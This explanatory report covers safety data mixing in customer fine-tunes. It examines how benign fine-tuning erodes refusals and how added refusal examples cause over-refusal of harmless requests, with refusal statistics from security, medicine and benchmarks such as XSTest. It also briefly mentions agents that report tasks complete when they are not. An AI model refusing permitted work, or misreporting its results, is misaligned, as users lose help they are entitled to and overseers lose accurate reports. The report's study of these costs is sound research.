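# Over-refusal and lost task performance when providers add safety data to customer fine-tunes

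## What does it mean to add safety data to a customer's fine-tune, and how are its costs measured?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. A business might use it to make a general chatbot write in the company's tone, or to improve it at one task, such as sorting insurance claims. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer then uses the resulting model over the internet. This training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when all the customer's examples are harmless. One remedy is for the provider to add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data, a practice known as safety data mixing. But the tuned model may then refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), do the customer's task less accurately, or lose some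 of the style that the customer trained for.

### How a provider fine-tunes a model for a customer

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the response that the model should learn to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where an example consists of a system prompt (standing instructions), a user message and a target response. The training program computes the probability that the model assigns to each target response, given the text before it, and takes the negative logarithm. The sum over all examples is the loss. A response that the model was already almost certain to produce adds almost nothing to the loss, while an unlikely one adds a lot. The program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, to reduce the loss.

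Customers control little of this process. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes customers who update a model with their own data without direct access to its parameters. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, customers could set only the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

Many of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin matrices that hold about 131,000 numbers in total.

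### Why ordinary data weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave it 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after. For Meta's Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

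Newer models have the same problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on two benign datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and harmfulness rose in every case. When they trained one model on its own answers to the training questions instead, harmfulness rose far less. The training procedure was the same in both runs, which suggests that harmfulness rises mainly because the content or format of the customer's data is new to the model.

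Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several later proposals, including a few outlier examples whose updates conflict with refusal, overly aggressive training settings, and the curvature of the loss. The paper itself proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism near the model's output that implements refusals.

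Researchers also disagree about how far the finding extends. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on seven datasets with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and found no rise in harmful answers as long as the data kept its usual format. They concluded that well-meaning customers with such tasks are unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *DataRx*. They trained three models on seven tasks and found that a tenfold higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) increased the loss of safety in all three models and on most of the tasks. The higher rate usually improved task accuracy too, so ordinary customers have good reason to choose it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety loss in two other models after training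 on school mathematics. Both papers used LoRA throughout, so training only a few weights evidently doesn't prevent safety loss.

The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on GSM8K, the standard set of school mathematics problems. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.19% to 0.26% on AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests. It rose from 2.75% to 11% on DirectHarm4, a list they wrote to cover more vulnerable categories. One of the two tests Eiras and colleagues used comes from the same source as AdvBench.

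### The mixing procedure

Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that closed services could mix mandatory safety data into every customer's training set. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on open models, where they control the whole training process.

1. The customer uploads n examples.
2. The provider draws m safety examples from its own stock. Each pairs a harmful request with a safe response, usually a refusal.
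3. The provider combines the two sets and shuffles them, so that refusals turn up throughout training instead of in one block.
4. The training program runs on all n + m examples with a single loss, and treats both kinds alike.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built the safety dataset that most of this research has used since. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a collection by the AI company Anthropic and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe responses. One of their examples appears below, next to an invented example from an online kitchenware shop.

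| | Request | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Customer example (invented) | The lid of my casserole arrived cracked. | Oh no! Send us a quick photo and we'll post you a new lid today. |
| Safety example (Bianchi and colleagues; request reworded, response shortened) | Explain, one step at a time, how to burgle a home. | "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot provide information …" |

The full response in the safety example consists of a refusal statement, which is the stock phrase that declines, and a rationale, which explains why, in this case that breaking into a house is against the law. The two rows also differ in voice. The shop wants a warm, brisk assistant, but the safety example trains the same weights to write formally.

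Qi et al., Eiras et al. and Lyu et al. all used this dataset, as did *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which describes mixing as a common approach. Their results therefore reflect the dataset's quirks, including GPT-3.5 Turbo's typical phrasing.

### How much safety data is "10%"?

Two easily confused quantities describe how much safety data is added. The mixing ratio, r = m/n, is the number of safety examples (m) divided by the number of customer examples (n). The safety share, s = m/(n + m), is the fraction of the whole training set made up of safety examples. Dividing the numerator and denominator of s by n gives s = r/(1 + r), so r = s/(1 − s).

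In their largest mix, Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 from Alpaca. The mixing ratio is 2,000/20,000, or 10%, and the safety share is 2,000/22,000, or 9.1%. At small doses the gap hardly matters, but it grows:

| Mixing ratio (r) | Safety share (s) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% |

A phrase like "50% safety data" could thus mean one safety example for every two customer examples, or one for every one.

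The share has a direct meaning in the training itself. If every example counts equally, then

average loss = (1 − s) × average loss on customer examples + s × average loss on safety examples.

So s is the weight that training gives to safety. If s is 9.1% and training uses batches of 128 examples, the size that Bianchi and colleagues used, each update to the model uses about 12 safety examples and 116 of the customer's.

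However, examples do not always count equally. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so long responses count more than short ones. If the customer's responses are 200 tokens long and the refusals are 50, the 2,000 refusals contribute 100,000 tokens and the customer's data contributes 4 million. The safety data is then 9.1% of the examples but 2.4% of the tokens.

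Repeated passes over the data also change the figure. Lyu and colleagues trained on GSM8K for six passes but on their 2,483 safety examples for only one. GSM8K's training set has 7,473 problems, according to Eiras and colleagues. If we count distinct examples, r is 33% and s is 25%. If we count every pass, the customer data grows to 44,838 examples, so r drops to 5.5% and s to 5.2%. Both counts are valid, but two experiments that report the same ratio can differ severalfold in how much safety training the model gets relative to customer training.

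The ratio also doesn't measure the quality of the examples. At the same r of 1%, Zhang and colleagues mixed random samples from two public safety datasets into Llama 3's training. Harmful answers averaged 20.2% without safety data, 7.5% with samples from Aegis, and 59.2% with samples from BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues attributed the increase with BeaverTails to noisy examples. Adding more safety data does not guarantee protection either. In *Context Confusion*, models learned behavior that was acceptable in a research setting and carried it over into a privacy-sensitive one, and safety data amounting to four times the task data did not reliably prevent this.

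### The measures

**Attack success rate (ASR)** measures the protection that is meant to justify the customer's losses. Testers give the model a list of harmful requests, a judge marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the ASR is the share marked unsafe, so a lower ASR is safer. The judge is nearly always another model, and the threshold for "unsafe" varies. Lyu and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if GPT-4 gives it the worst score out of five, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the verdict of a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. ASRs should therefore be compared only within the same experiment.

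Measuring **over-refusal** requires the opposite kind of test, with requests that a model should answer. The usual one is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target (killing weeds), and others involve a fictional setting, a definition or a historical event. A model could get a perfect score on these by answering everything, so XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

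The measured refusal rate depends on how responses are labeled. Röttger and colleagues distinguish full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model declines and then helps anyway, or lectures first. Three of them labeled the responses by hand, two to each prompt, and agreed at least 93.8% of the time for every model. They also tried two automatic methods on the same responses. For the version of Llama 2 that refused most, full and partial refusals together came to 59.6% by hand, 48.4% with a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and 36% with GPT-4 as the judge. The phrase search also counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal, because it opened with "I'm sorry". All three methods ranked the five models in much the same order, so over-refusal rates are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often any one model refuses.

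XSTest is also limited by its prompts, which are short English questions with no surrounding conversation. Some types are contrived, such as requests for James Bond's social security number. Bianchi and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues each used only 50 of the prompts, so one changed answer moves the rate by two percentage points. The test also does not sample any particular customer's traffic. A model for a garden center whose users often ask about killing weeds could over-refuse much more than its XSTest score implies, while one for a translation service could over-refuse much less.

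**Task accuracy** is the tuned model's score on examples of the customer's task that it did not train on. Scoring is straightforward when there is a right answer. Zhang and colleagues compare final numbers in mathematics and chosen options in multiple-choice tests, run the code the model writes, and use an automatic quality score for translation. Small test sets also limit precision here. Their coding test has 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points.

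**Stylistic fidelity** is how closely the tuned model keeps the tone, format or persona of the customer's examples. It has no such answer key, so someone has to compare the model's responses with the customer's and judge how similar they are. General quality ratings are a poor substitute. Bianchi and colleagues compared pairs of responses by hand, but they asked which was better, so a polite, competent answer in the wrong voice could be rated higher.

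### Compared with what?

A cost is the difference between the model fine-tuned with safety data and a baseline model. The baseline can reasonably be either the same fine-tune without safety data or the original model before the customer's fine-tuning. The following results, all rates of harmful answers, show how much the two baselines can differ.

| Experiment | Original model | Fine-tuned without safety data | Fine-tuned with safety data |
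|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, 500 safety examples | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Lyu and colleagues: Llama 2 on GSM8K, DirectHarm4 test | 2.75% | 11% | 0.25% |
| Lyu and colleagues: the same models, harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems | 4% | 22% | 14% |

In the first and third rows, the mixed model does better than one baseline and worse than the other. It beats both only in the second row, where the test requests closely resemble the safety examples.

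Whether safety data appears to raise or lower over-refusal can also depend on the baseline. In the experiments of Eiras and colleagues, the original Llama 2 refused 78% of the XSTest prompts, an unusually high rate. They fine-tuned it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, mixed with various kinds and amounts of safety data. Every mixed model refused less than 78%, but their most protective method, which rewrites the safety examples to match the customer's format, typically led to more refusals than the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain fine-tune refuses 20% of harmless prompts and the mixed one 45%. Adding safety data would then have more than doubled over-refusal relative to the plain fine-tune, even though the mixed model would still refuse far less than the original.

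The plain fine-tune is the baseline to use for measuring the effect of adding safety data, because it isolates that effect. It is also the natural baseline for task accuracy. If a customer's accuracy rises from 60% to 77% but the plain fine-tune would have reached 80%, the customer has gained 17 points overall but lost 3 to the safety data. Comparing with the original model instead shows what users will notice when the customer switches over. This second comparison means little in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, because they started from a version of LLaMA without any safety training, whereas a provider's customers start from a model that already refuses.

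Even the better baseline, the plain fine-tune, has three limitations. First, the mixed run has more examples, so at a mixing ratio of 10% it makes 10% more updates per epoch, and the two runs differ in length as well as content. Second, some of the difference between runs may be chance. Fraser and colleagues got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 with one model and one dataset by changing only the random seed, and many mixing results come from a single run. Third, a plain fine-tune may answer more harmless prompts only because it now refuses very little. In that case, some of the over-refusal that appears when a provider adds safety data is caution the original model already had, so an XSTest score means little without the ASR.

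## Why do models refuse harmless requests after safety data is added, and how often?

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests also tends to refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as the harmless prompts in XSTest. Researchers call these pseudo-harmful prompts.

Bianchi and colleagues published the first clear measurement of the effect. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave an overcautious response to more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts they tried. Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples, but the first 500 to 1,000 reduced harmful responses substantially and provided most of the protection. The tuned models still responded to general-purpose instructions, so they mainly refused prompts that sounded dangerous.

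The result is imprecise because, with 50 prompts and a rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points either way. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, and 20 of them were nonsense questions about discrimination that few companies' users would send. LLaMA 7B also lacked the safety training that a provider's model already has.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the recipe on three newer base models (models that have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants). They combined 20,000 Alpaca examples with 1,000 safety examples, a mixing ratio of 5%. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest to about three quarters. They then tested the models on XSTest and four other sets of pseudo-harmful prompts. The refusal rates were as follows:

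| Model | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27% | 12% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 13% | 66% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 6% | 41% | 11% | 15% |

The tuned Qwen2.5-7B refuses 13% or 66% of prompts labeled harmless, depending on who wrote them. Another model generated the OR-Bench prompts from lists of toxic words, and only models checked them, so some may not be harmless. Lu and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, the crudest of the methods that Röttger and colleagues compared. Over-refusal is well established, but there is no single rate for it.

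### How a refusal spreads from one prompt to another

A neural network has no separate entry for each prompt it has seen. All prompts share the same weights, so an adjustment that makes the model refuse one prompt changes its response to others too. Lu and colleagues describe the size of this side effect with an equation from earlier work on learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. For a training prompt x with target response y, and some other prompt x′, one small training step has this effect:

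change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate. G(x, y) measures how far the model's current prediction for x is from the target, so it is large when the model gives the target a low probability and close to zero once the model has learned it. A(x′) converts changes in the model's raw output scores into changes in log-probability. The kernel, K(x′, x), multiplies each weight's influence on the output for x by its influence on the output for x′, then adds up the products. If the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large and most of what the model learns from x carries over to x′. K is near zero if they depend on different weights.

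In a simplified example with invented numbers, a single score determines the model's chance of refusing a prompt. The score starts at −4 for every prompt, which means a 2% chance of refusal. Safety training raises a harmful prompt's score by 6 points, to +2, and its chance of refusal to 88%. A pseudo-harmful prompt whose kernel value with the harmful prompt is 0.8 times the harmful prompt's value with itself gets 80% of that increase, so its score rises to 0.8 and its chance of refusal to 69%. A question about the weather, with a relative kernel value of 0.2, ends with a 6% chance of refusal.

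Lu and colleagues measured the kernel during safety training, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 pseudo-harmful ones and 25 ordinary ones. They looked only at the first token of each response, because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. The kernel between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts started high and stayed roughly stable, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to teach the model to separate the two. Adding an earlier training stage designed to push the two kinds of prompt apart lowered the kernel between them. After the usual safety training, Qwen2.5-7B then refused 29% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 66% without the added stage, and kept almost the same protection. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the outcome.

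The tendency to refuse also starts to spread early in training. Lu and colleagues measured how likely the smallest model was to begin its reply with any of a list of refusal phrases. For a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, although the model still answered such requests. They consider a model in this state fragile, because a small change in the wording could make it refuse. But the list includes "No," and "It is not recommended to", which can also begin a good answer, so the 10% probably overstates the tendency.

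The kernel measurement has a gap: it gives the strength of the connection between two prompts but not its direction. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, supply the direction. They computed gradients, which determine how training on an example changes the weights, for Llama 2's 7B chat model. For each pseudo-harmful prompt they computed one gradient for refusing it and another for answering it properly, and compared both with the gradients from harmful prompts. The harmful gradients resembled the refusing gradient more closely. In their derivation, a small step on harmful examples changes the model's preference for refusing a pseudo-harmful prompt over answering it by about

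η × (overlap with the refusing gradient − overlap with the answering gradient).

The difference was positive on average, so each training step on harmful examples tends to make the model more likely to refuse the harmless look-alike too. The gradients from harmful examples were also very similar to one another, so their effects add up over many examples, whereas the gradients from ordinary examples point in many directions and partly cancel.

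Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of the prompts at each layer. Harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts formed visibly different groups at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more and more in later layers. If the plots are reliable, the model has the information to tell the two apart midway through but uses it less by the time it responds. However, such plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in a plot may still be separable in the full space.

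### Harmless words that become triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the similarity account with ordinary text instead of gradients. Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless material, and training teaches the model to associate refusal with all of it. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also mentions an office and a cabinet, and asks for step-by-step instructions. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each safety example and keep the rest, so the filing cabinet example became a request to retrieve documents legally. They then gave the edited requests to a version of Llama 3 that had been "uncensored", or altered to stop refusing.

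Before safety training, this model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training with a weight of 0.2 on the safety examples and 0.8 on Alpaca, it refused 71% of them and 45% of looser paraphrases, which dropped some of the original people, objects or actions. After training on safety examples alone, it refused every cleaned-up request and 96% of the looser paraphrases. The closer a harmless request was to a safety example, the more likely the model was to refuse it, as the kernel equation predicts.

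Xue and colleagues found that after safety training with Alpaca as the harmless data, the altered Llama 3 refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a similarly altered Qwen2.5 refused 30.4%. Neither had refused any beforehand. Few of these problems contain anything that sounds dangerous, so alarming words can't explain the refusals. When they replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned-up requests, both models refused less than 1% of the problems.

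These figures are hard to reconcile with the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, whose models kept answering general instructions. Xue and colleagues don't give the safety weight behind the mathematics results, and it may have been much higher than in an ordinary mixture. They also counted refusals by keyword. The most likely explanation is that a model given heavy safety training can start refusing by default and answer only requests that resemble the harmless examples in its training data.

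A customer's own data may protect against over-refusal on the tasks it covers. In safety data mixing, that data supplies the harmless examples, so a mathematics tutor's training set is full of mathematics problems with answers. By the kernel equation, those examples lower the chance of refusal on similar problems, but have a weaker effect on requests that don't resemble them. A tutor trained on algebra exercises might therefore answer algebra questions but refuse a student who asks how to kill time before an exam. This is an inference from the equation, and none of these experiments tested it on a real customer's dataset.

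### The part of the safety example that does the damage

The wording of the safety responses matters a great deal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests the same and varied only the responses. They trained four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, a mixing ratio of 25%. Most responses in that dataset state the refusal and then give the rationale. Kim and Kim used another model to rewrite every response in this form, then produced several versions of the training set.

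In one group of versions, they moved the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the middle or the end. In another, they kept only the statement, only the rationale, or both. In the last group, which had no refusal statements, they varied how specifically the rationale referred to the request. For a question about making fake money, a request-specific rationale would be that counterfeiting is illegal, while a generic one would be that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

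They tested each model on safe prompts from XSTest and OKTest and on harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. A judge model classified whether each response complied. For the safe prompts, it used a strict standard that counted an apology followed by vague help as a refusal. Five graduate students labeled 550 responses by the same standard, and their labels closely matched the judge's.

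Each cell below shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered (higher is better), followed by the share of harmful MaliciousInstruct requests that it answered (lower is better).

| Base model | Statement and rationale | Statement only | Rationale only | Request-specific rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% / 2% | 48% / 2% | 71% / 6% | 80% / 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% / 0% | 56% / 1% | 75% / 6% | 83% / 8% |
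| Gemma-2-9B | 44% / 3% | 50% / 0% | 68% / 3% | 72% / 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% / 2% | 31% / 0% | 65% / 3% | 72% / 6% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of the safe prompts when the safety data used the usual kind of response. Deleting the refusal statement and keeping the explanation cut that to 29%, and using an explanation that named the specific danger cut it to 20%. The other three models followed the same pattern. Request-specific explanations outperformed generic ones by 12 to 14 points in all four models.

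Moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share of safe prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 39% to 60%, even though the response still contained a refusal. This fits Lu and colleagues' focus on the first token. If every safety example opens with the same words, each one raises the probability of the same first token, and these increases add up.

The loss in safety was small, and in some cases there was none. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of harmful requests with or without the statement, and 4% with request-specific rationales. On MaliciousInstruct, its rate rose from 2% with the statement to 6% without it and 5% with request-specific rationales. Mistral-7B changed most, rising from 0% on MaliciousInstruct to 8% with request-specific rationales. When Kim and Kim had GPT-5.1 judge the same experiment, no model's rate on MaliciousInstruct rose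 by more than 2 points, so part of the increase may come from the first judge. On four tests that include requests written to get around a model's defenses, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both the rationales and the statement.

Kim and Kim tested whether rationales reduce over-refusal only because they are longer than stock phrases and give the model more to learn from. They cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of the average refusal statement. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, slightly more than with full rationales. The same ordering held in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and with larger safety sets.

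Kim and Kim then tested why the statement does so much harm by replacing it with a friendly phrase, "Thank you for asking!", at the start of every rationale. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal. The phrase has nothing to do with danger. It had this effect because it opened every safety example and none of the ordinary ones, so it could serve as a switch between two ways of responding. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the friendly opening warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a professional, while the model trained on plain rationales explained how to use epoxy putty.

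Varying the statement's wording helped less than removing the statement. With 15 different wordings, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of the safe prompts, but Gemma-2-9B did not improve.

Kim and Kim also tested which words in a prompt set off the refusal. They blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the model's prediction of its first token changed. They checked 79 XSTest prompts by hand. In the model trained with refusal statements, the prediction depended mainly on a risky word such as "kill" for 48 of the prompts. In the model trained on rationales alone, this happened for none of them, and the prediction depended on words that carried the meaning of the request for 78.

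They also attached refusal statements only to the safety examples that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with "kill" prompts barely changed. However, compliance with "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% even when a different word was chosen. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so a change of a few percentage points means little.

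Two features of the design limit what a provider can conclude from these numbers. Kim and Kim had no run without safety data, so their results compare kinds of safety examples with each other but don't measure how much any of them raises refusals above a plain fine-tune. They also used base models, as Bianchi and colleagues did. The developers' own assistant versions of the same four models answered between 76% and 96% of the safe XSTest prompts. The most compliant of these, Mistral's, also answered most of the harmful requests.

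The kernel equation gives some reason to expect a smaller effect in a model that already refuses. If the model already gives nearly the response in the safety example, G is small, so training on that example should change its other responses little. A model that refuses in different words would still be trained toward the new phrasing, so the advantage may depend on whether the provider writes safety examples in the model's own style.

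### Refusals in medicine and security

The best evidence on how often models refuse real, harmless requests comes from computer security, where defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

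Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Since the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, about 5% of prompts must have contained such words, and nearly nine in ten refusals involved prompts with none of the listed words. Consistent with this, Campbell and colleagues found that a numerical summary of a prompt's meaning predicted refusals far better than the keywords did. Models also refused prompts that mentioned authorization more often than those that didn't, at 21.8% against 11.6%.

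Medicine also has many harmless requests that sound alarming. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, includes phrases such as "kill cancer cells" and a request to define a lethal dose of morphine. Yet measured refusal rates are mostly low. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models refused between 0% and 0.44% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which used 610 conversations about mental health, only two of 20 models refused anything. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% and Claude Fable 5 0.5%.

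Claude Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight biomedical tests, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). On two of the tests, the refusals clustered in basic science topics, such as how drugs act on receptors, rather than in questions with frightening words. The cause is unknown, and could as easily be a separate filter around the model as the model's training. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. The models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse noticeably more harmless ones, so a model can evidently be safe without being overcautious.

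These are all general or medical models, not customer fine-tunes with added safety data. Customers can use their refusal rates to estimate how many refusals to expect before the provider adds safety data, and to see how much the rate depends on the subject.

### From a test score to a customer's loss

A refusal rate on XSTest becomes a cost only when users send requests of that kind. The simplest estimate is

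extra refused requests = traffic × share of pseudo-harmful requests × rise in their refusal rate.

The table below covers three imaginary services that each receive 100,000 harmless requests a month. Nobody has measured how much refusals rise over a plain fine-tune for these services, so the table assumes 20 percentage points, roughly in line with the refusal rates that Lu and colleagues found on most of their tests. Those were total rates, and a plain fine-tune would have refused some of the same prompts, so the rise in their experiments was probably smaller. The 5% share for security comes from the competition prompts, and the other two shares are guesses. The last column adds a rise of 0.1 percentage points in refusals of all other requests.

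| Service | Pseudo-harmful share | Extra refusals of pseudo-harmful requests | Extra refusals of other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutor | 0.1% | 20 | 100 |
| Medical information | 2% | 400 | 98 |
| Security help desk | 5% | 1,000 | 95 |

With the same safety data, the security company loses 50 times as many pseudo-harmful requests as the tutor, entirely because their users ask different things. The security estimate is also the most uncertain. Keywords missed most of the refusals in the competition, so the share of requests that sound harmful to a model is probably well above 5%. The estimates depend just as much on the assumed rise in refusals. At 13%, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B refused requests on OKTest, the help desk would lose 650 requests a month. At 66%, the model's refusal rate on OR-Bench, it would lose 3,300.

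Refusals also harm some customers more than others. A person can rephrase a refused question about malware, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent often can't, and may report its task as complete while the system is still exposed.

For the tutor, the last column matters most. The tutor would lose five times as many requests to a 0.1-point rise in ordinary refusals as to all the pseudo-harmful prompts together. XSTest cannot detect such a rise because it contains no ordinary requests, and general tests of the usual size would miss it too. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, took 300 ordinary instructions from one general test. A model that answers all 300 could still refuse up to about 1% of ordinary requests, or 1,000 a month for the tutor. A provider would have to run both versions of the model on many thousands of the customer's own requests to detect a rise of 0.1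 points.

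## Does the model get worse at the customer's task?

When a model fine-tuned as a mathematics tutor refuses a problem, the refusal counts as a wrong answer, so over-refusal on the customer's task lowers task accuracy. Safety data could also lower accuracy without causing refusals, by using up training that would otherwise go to the task or by changing the weights in ways that hurt task performance. In controlled experiments, the combined effect is usually small. At a mixing ratio of 1%, accuracy rises about as often as it falls, and most changes are under one percentage point.

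### Accuracy with and without safety data

Each row below compares two fine-tunes that differ only in whether the researchers added safety data. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how a passage continues, and MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

| Experiment | Safety data | Test | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
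| Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | r = 10% | BoolQ | 77.16 | 77.09 | −0.07 |
| | | OpenBookQA | 34.8 | 34.6 | −0.2 |
| | | PIQA | 79.65 | 79.33 | −0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | r = 1%, random BeaverTails | GSM8K | 66.19 | 65.81 | −0.38 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-7B | | GSM8K | 76.80 | 76.50 | −0.30 |
| Same, Mistral-7B | | GSM8K | 54.36 | 50.27 | −4.09 |
| Same, Mistral-7B | | HellaSwag | 93.14 | 93.99 | +0.85 |
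| Eiras and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 50% | HellaSwag | 93.63 | 92.14 | −1.49 |
| | | MMLU | 54.99 | 53.15 | −1.84 |
| | | PIQA | 81.18 | 82.21 | +1.03 |
| Same, GPT-3.5 | 10% | PIQA | 86.89 | 88.52 | +1.63 |
| | | PIQA, reworded | 76.12 | 20.89 | −55.23 |

Bianchi and colleagues found that scores changed by only a few questions when they added safety examples. With 2,000 safety examples, the model correctly answered about two fewer of the 3,270 BoolQ questions, one fewer of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, and six fewer of the 1,838 PIQA questions. With fewer examples, scores moved up and down without a trend. Falcon 7B, another model they tuned, did slightly better on BoolQ and PIQA with 2,000 safety examples than with none.

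However, the model was trained on Alpaca's everyday instructions, while these benchmarks mostly test knowledge it already had. The standard software for such tests also compares the probabilities of the offered answers, so the model has no opportunity to refuse. AlpacaEval, which collects free-text responses to instructions, is closer to the training data. On 300 of its prompts, ChatGPT preferred the tuned model's response to an older OpenAI model's 30.2% of the time when the tuned model was trained without safety data, and 33.0% when it was trained with 2,000 safety examples. That difference is within sampling error, so the test found no loss, but it could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Bianchi and colleagues were certain that enough safety data would damage the model, but they tested no more than 2,000 examples.

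Zhang and colleagues trained their three models on seven tasks for one epoch, with a mixing ratio of 1%, and tested them on the same tasks. For GSM8K, that meant about 72 safety examples alongside 7,168 mathematics problems. They report that accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points.

Their detailed results support this. They include 42 comparisons between a plain fine-tune and one with randomly sampled safety data from Aegis or BeaverTails. With the safety data, scores fell in 20 comparisons, rose in 19 and stayed the same in three, for an average loss of 0.15 points. Only Mistral's GSM8K scores changed by more than 2 points, falling by 4.1 with BeaverTails and 2.2 with Aegis.

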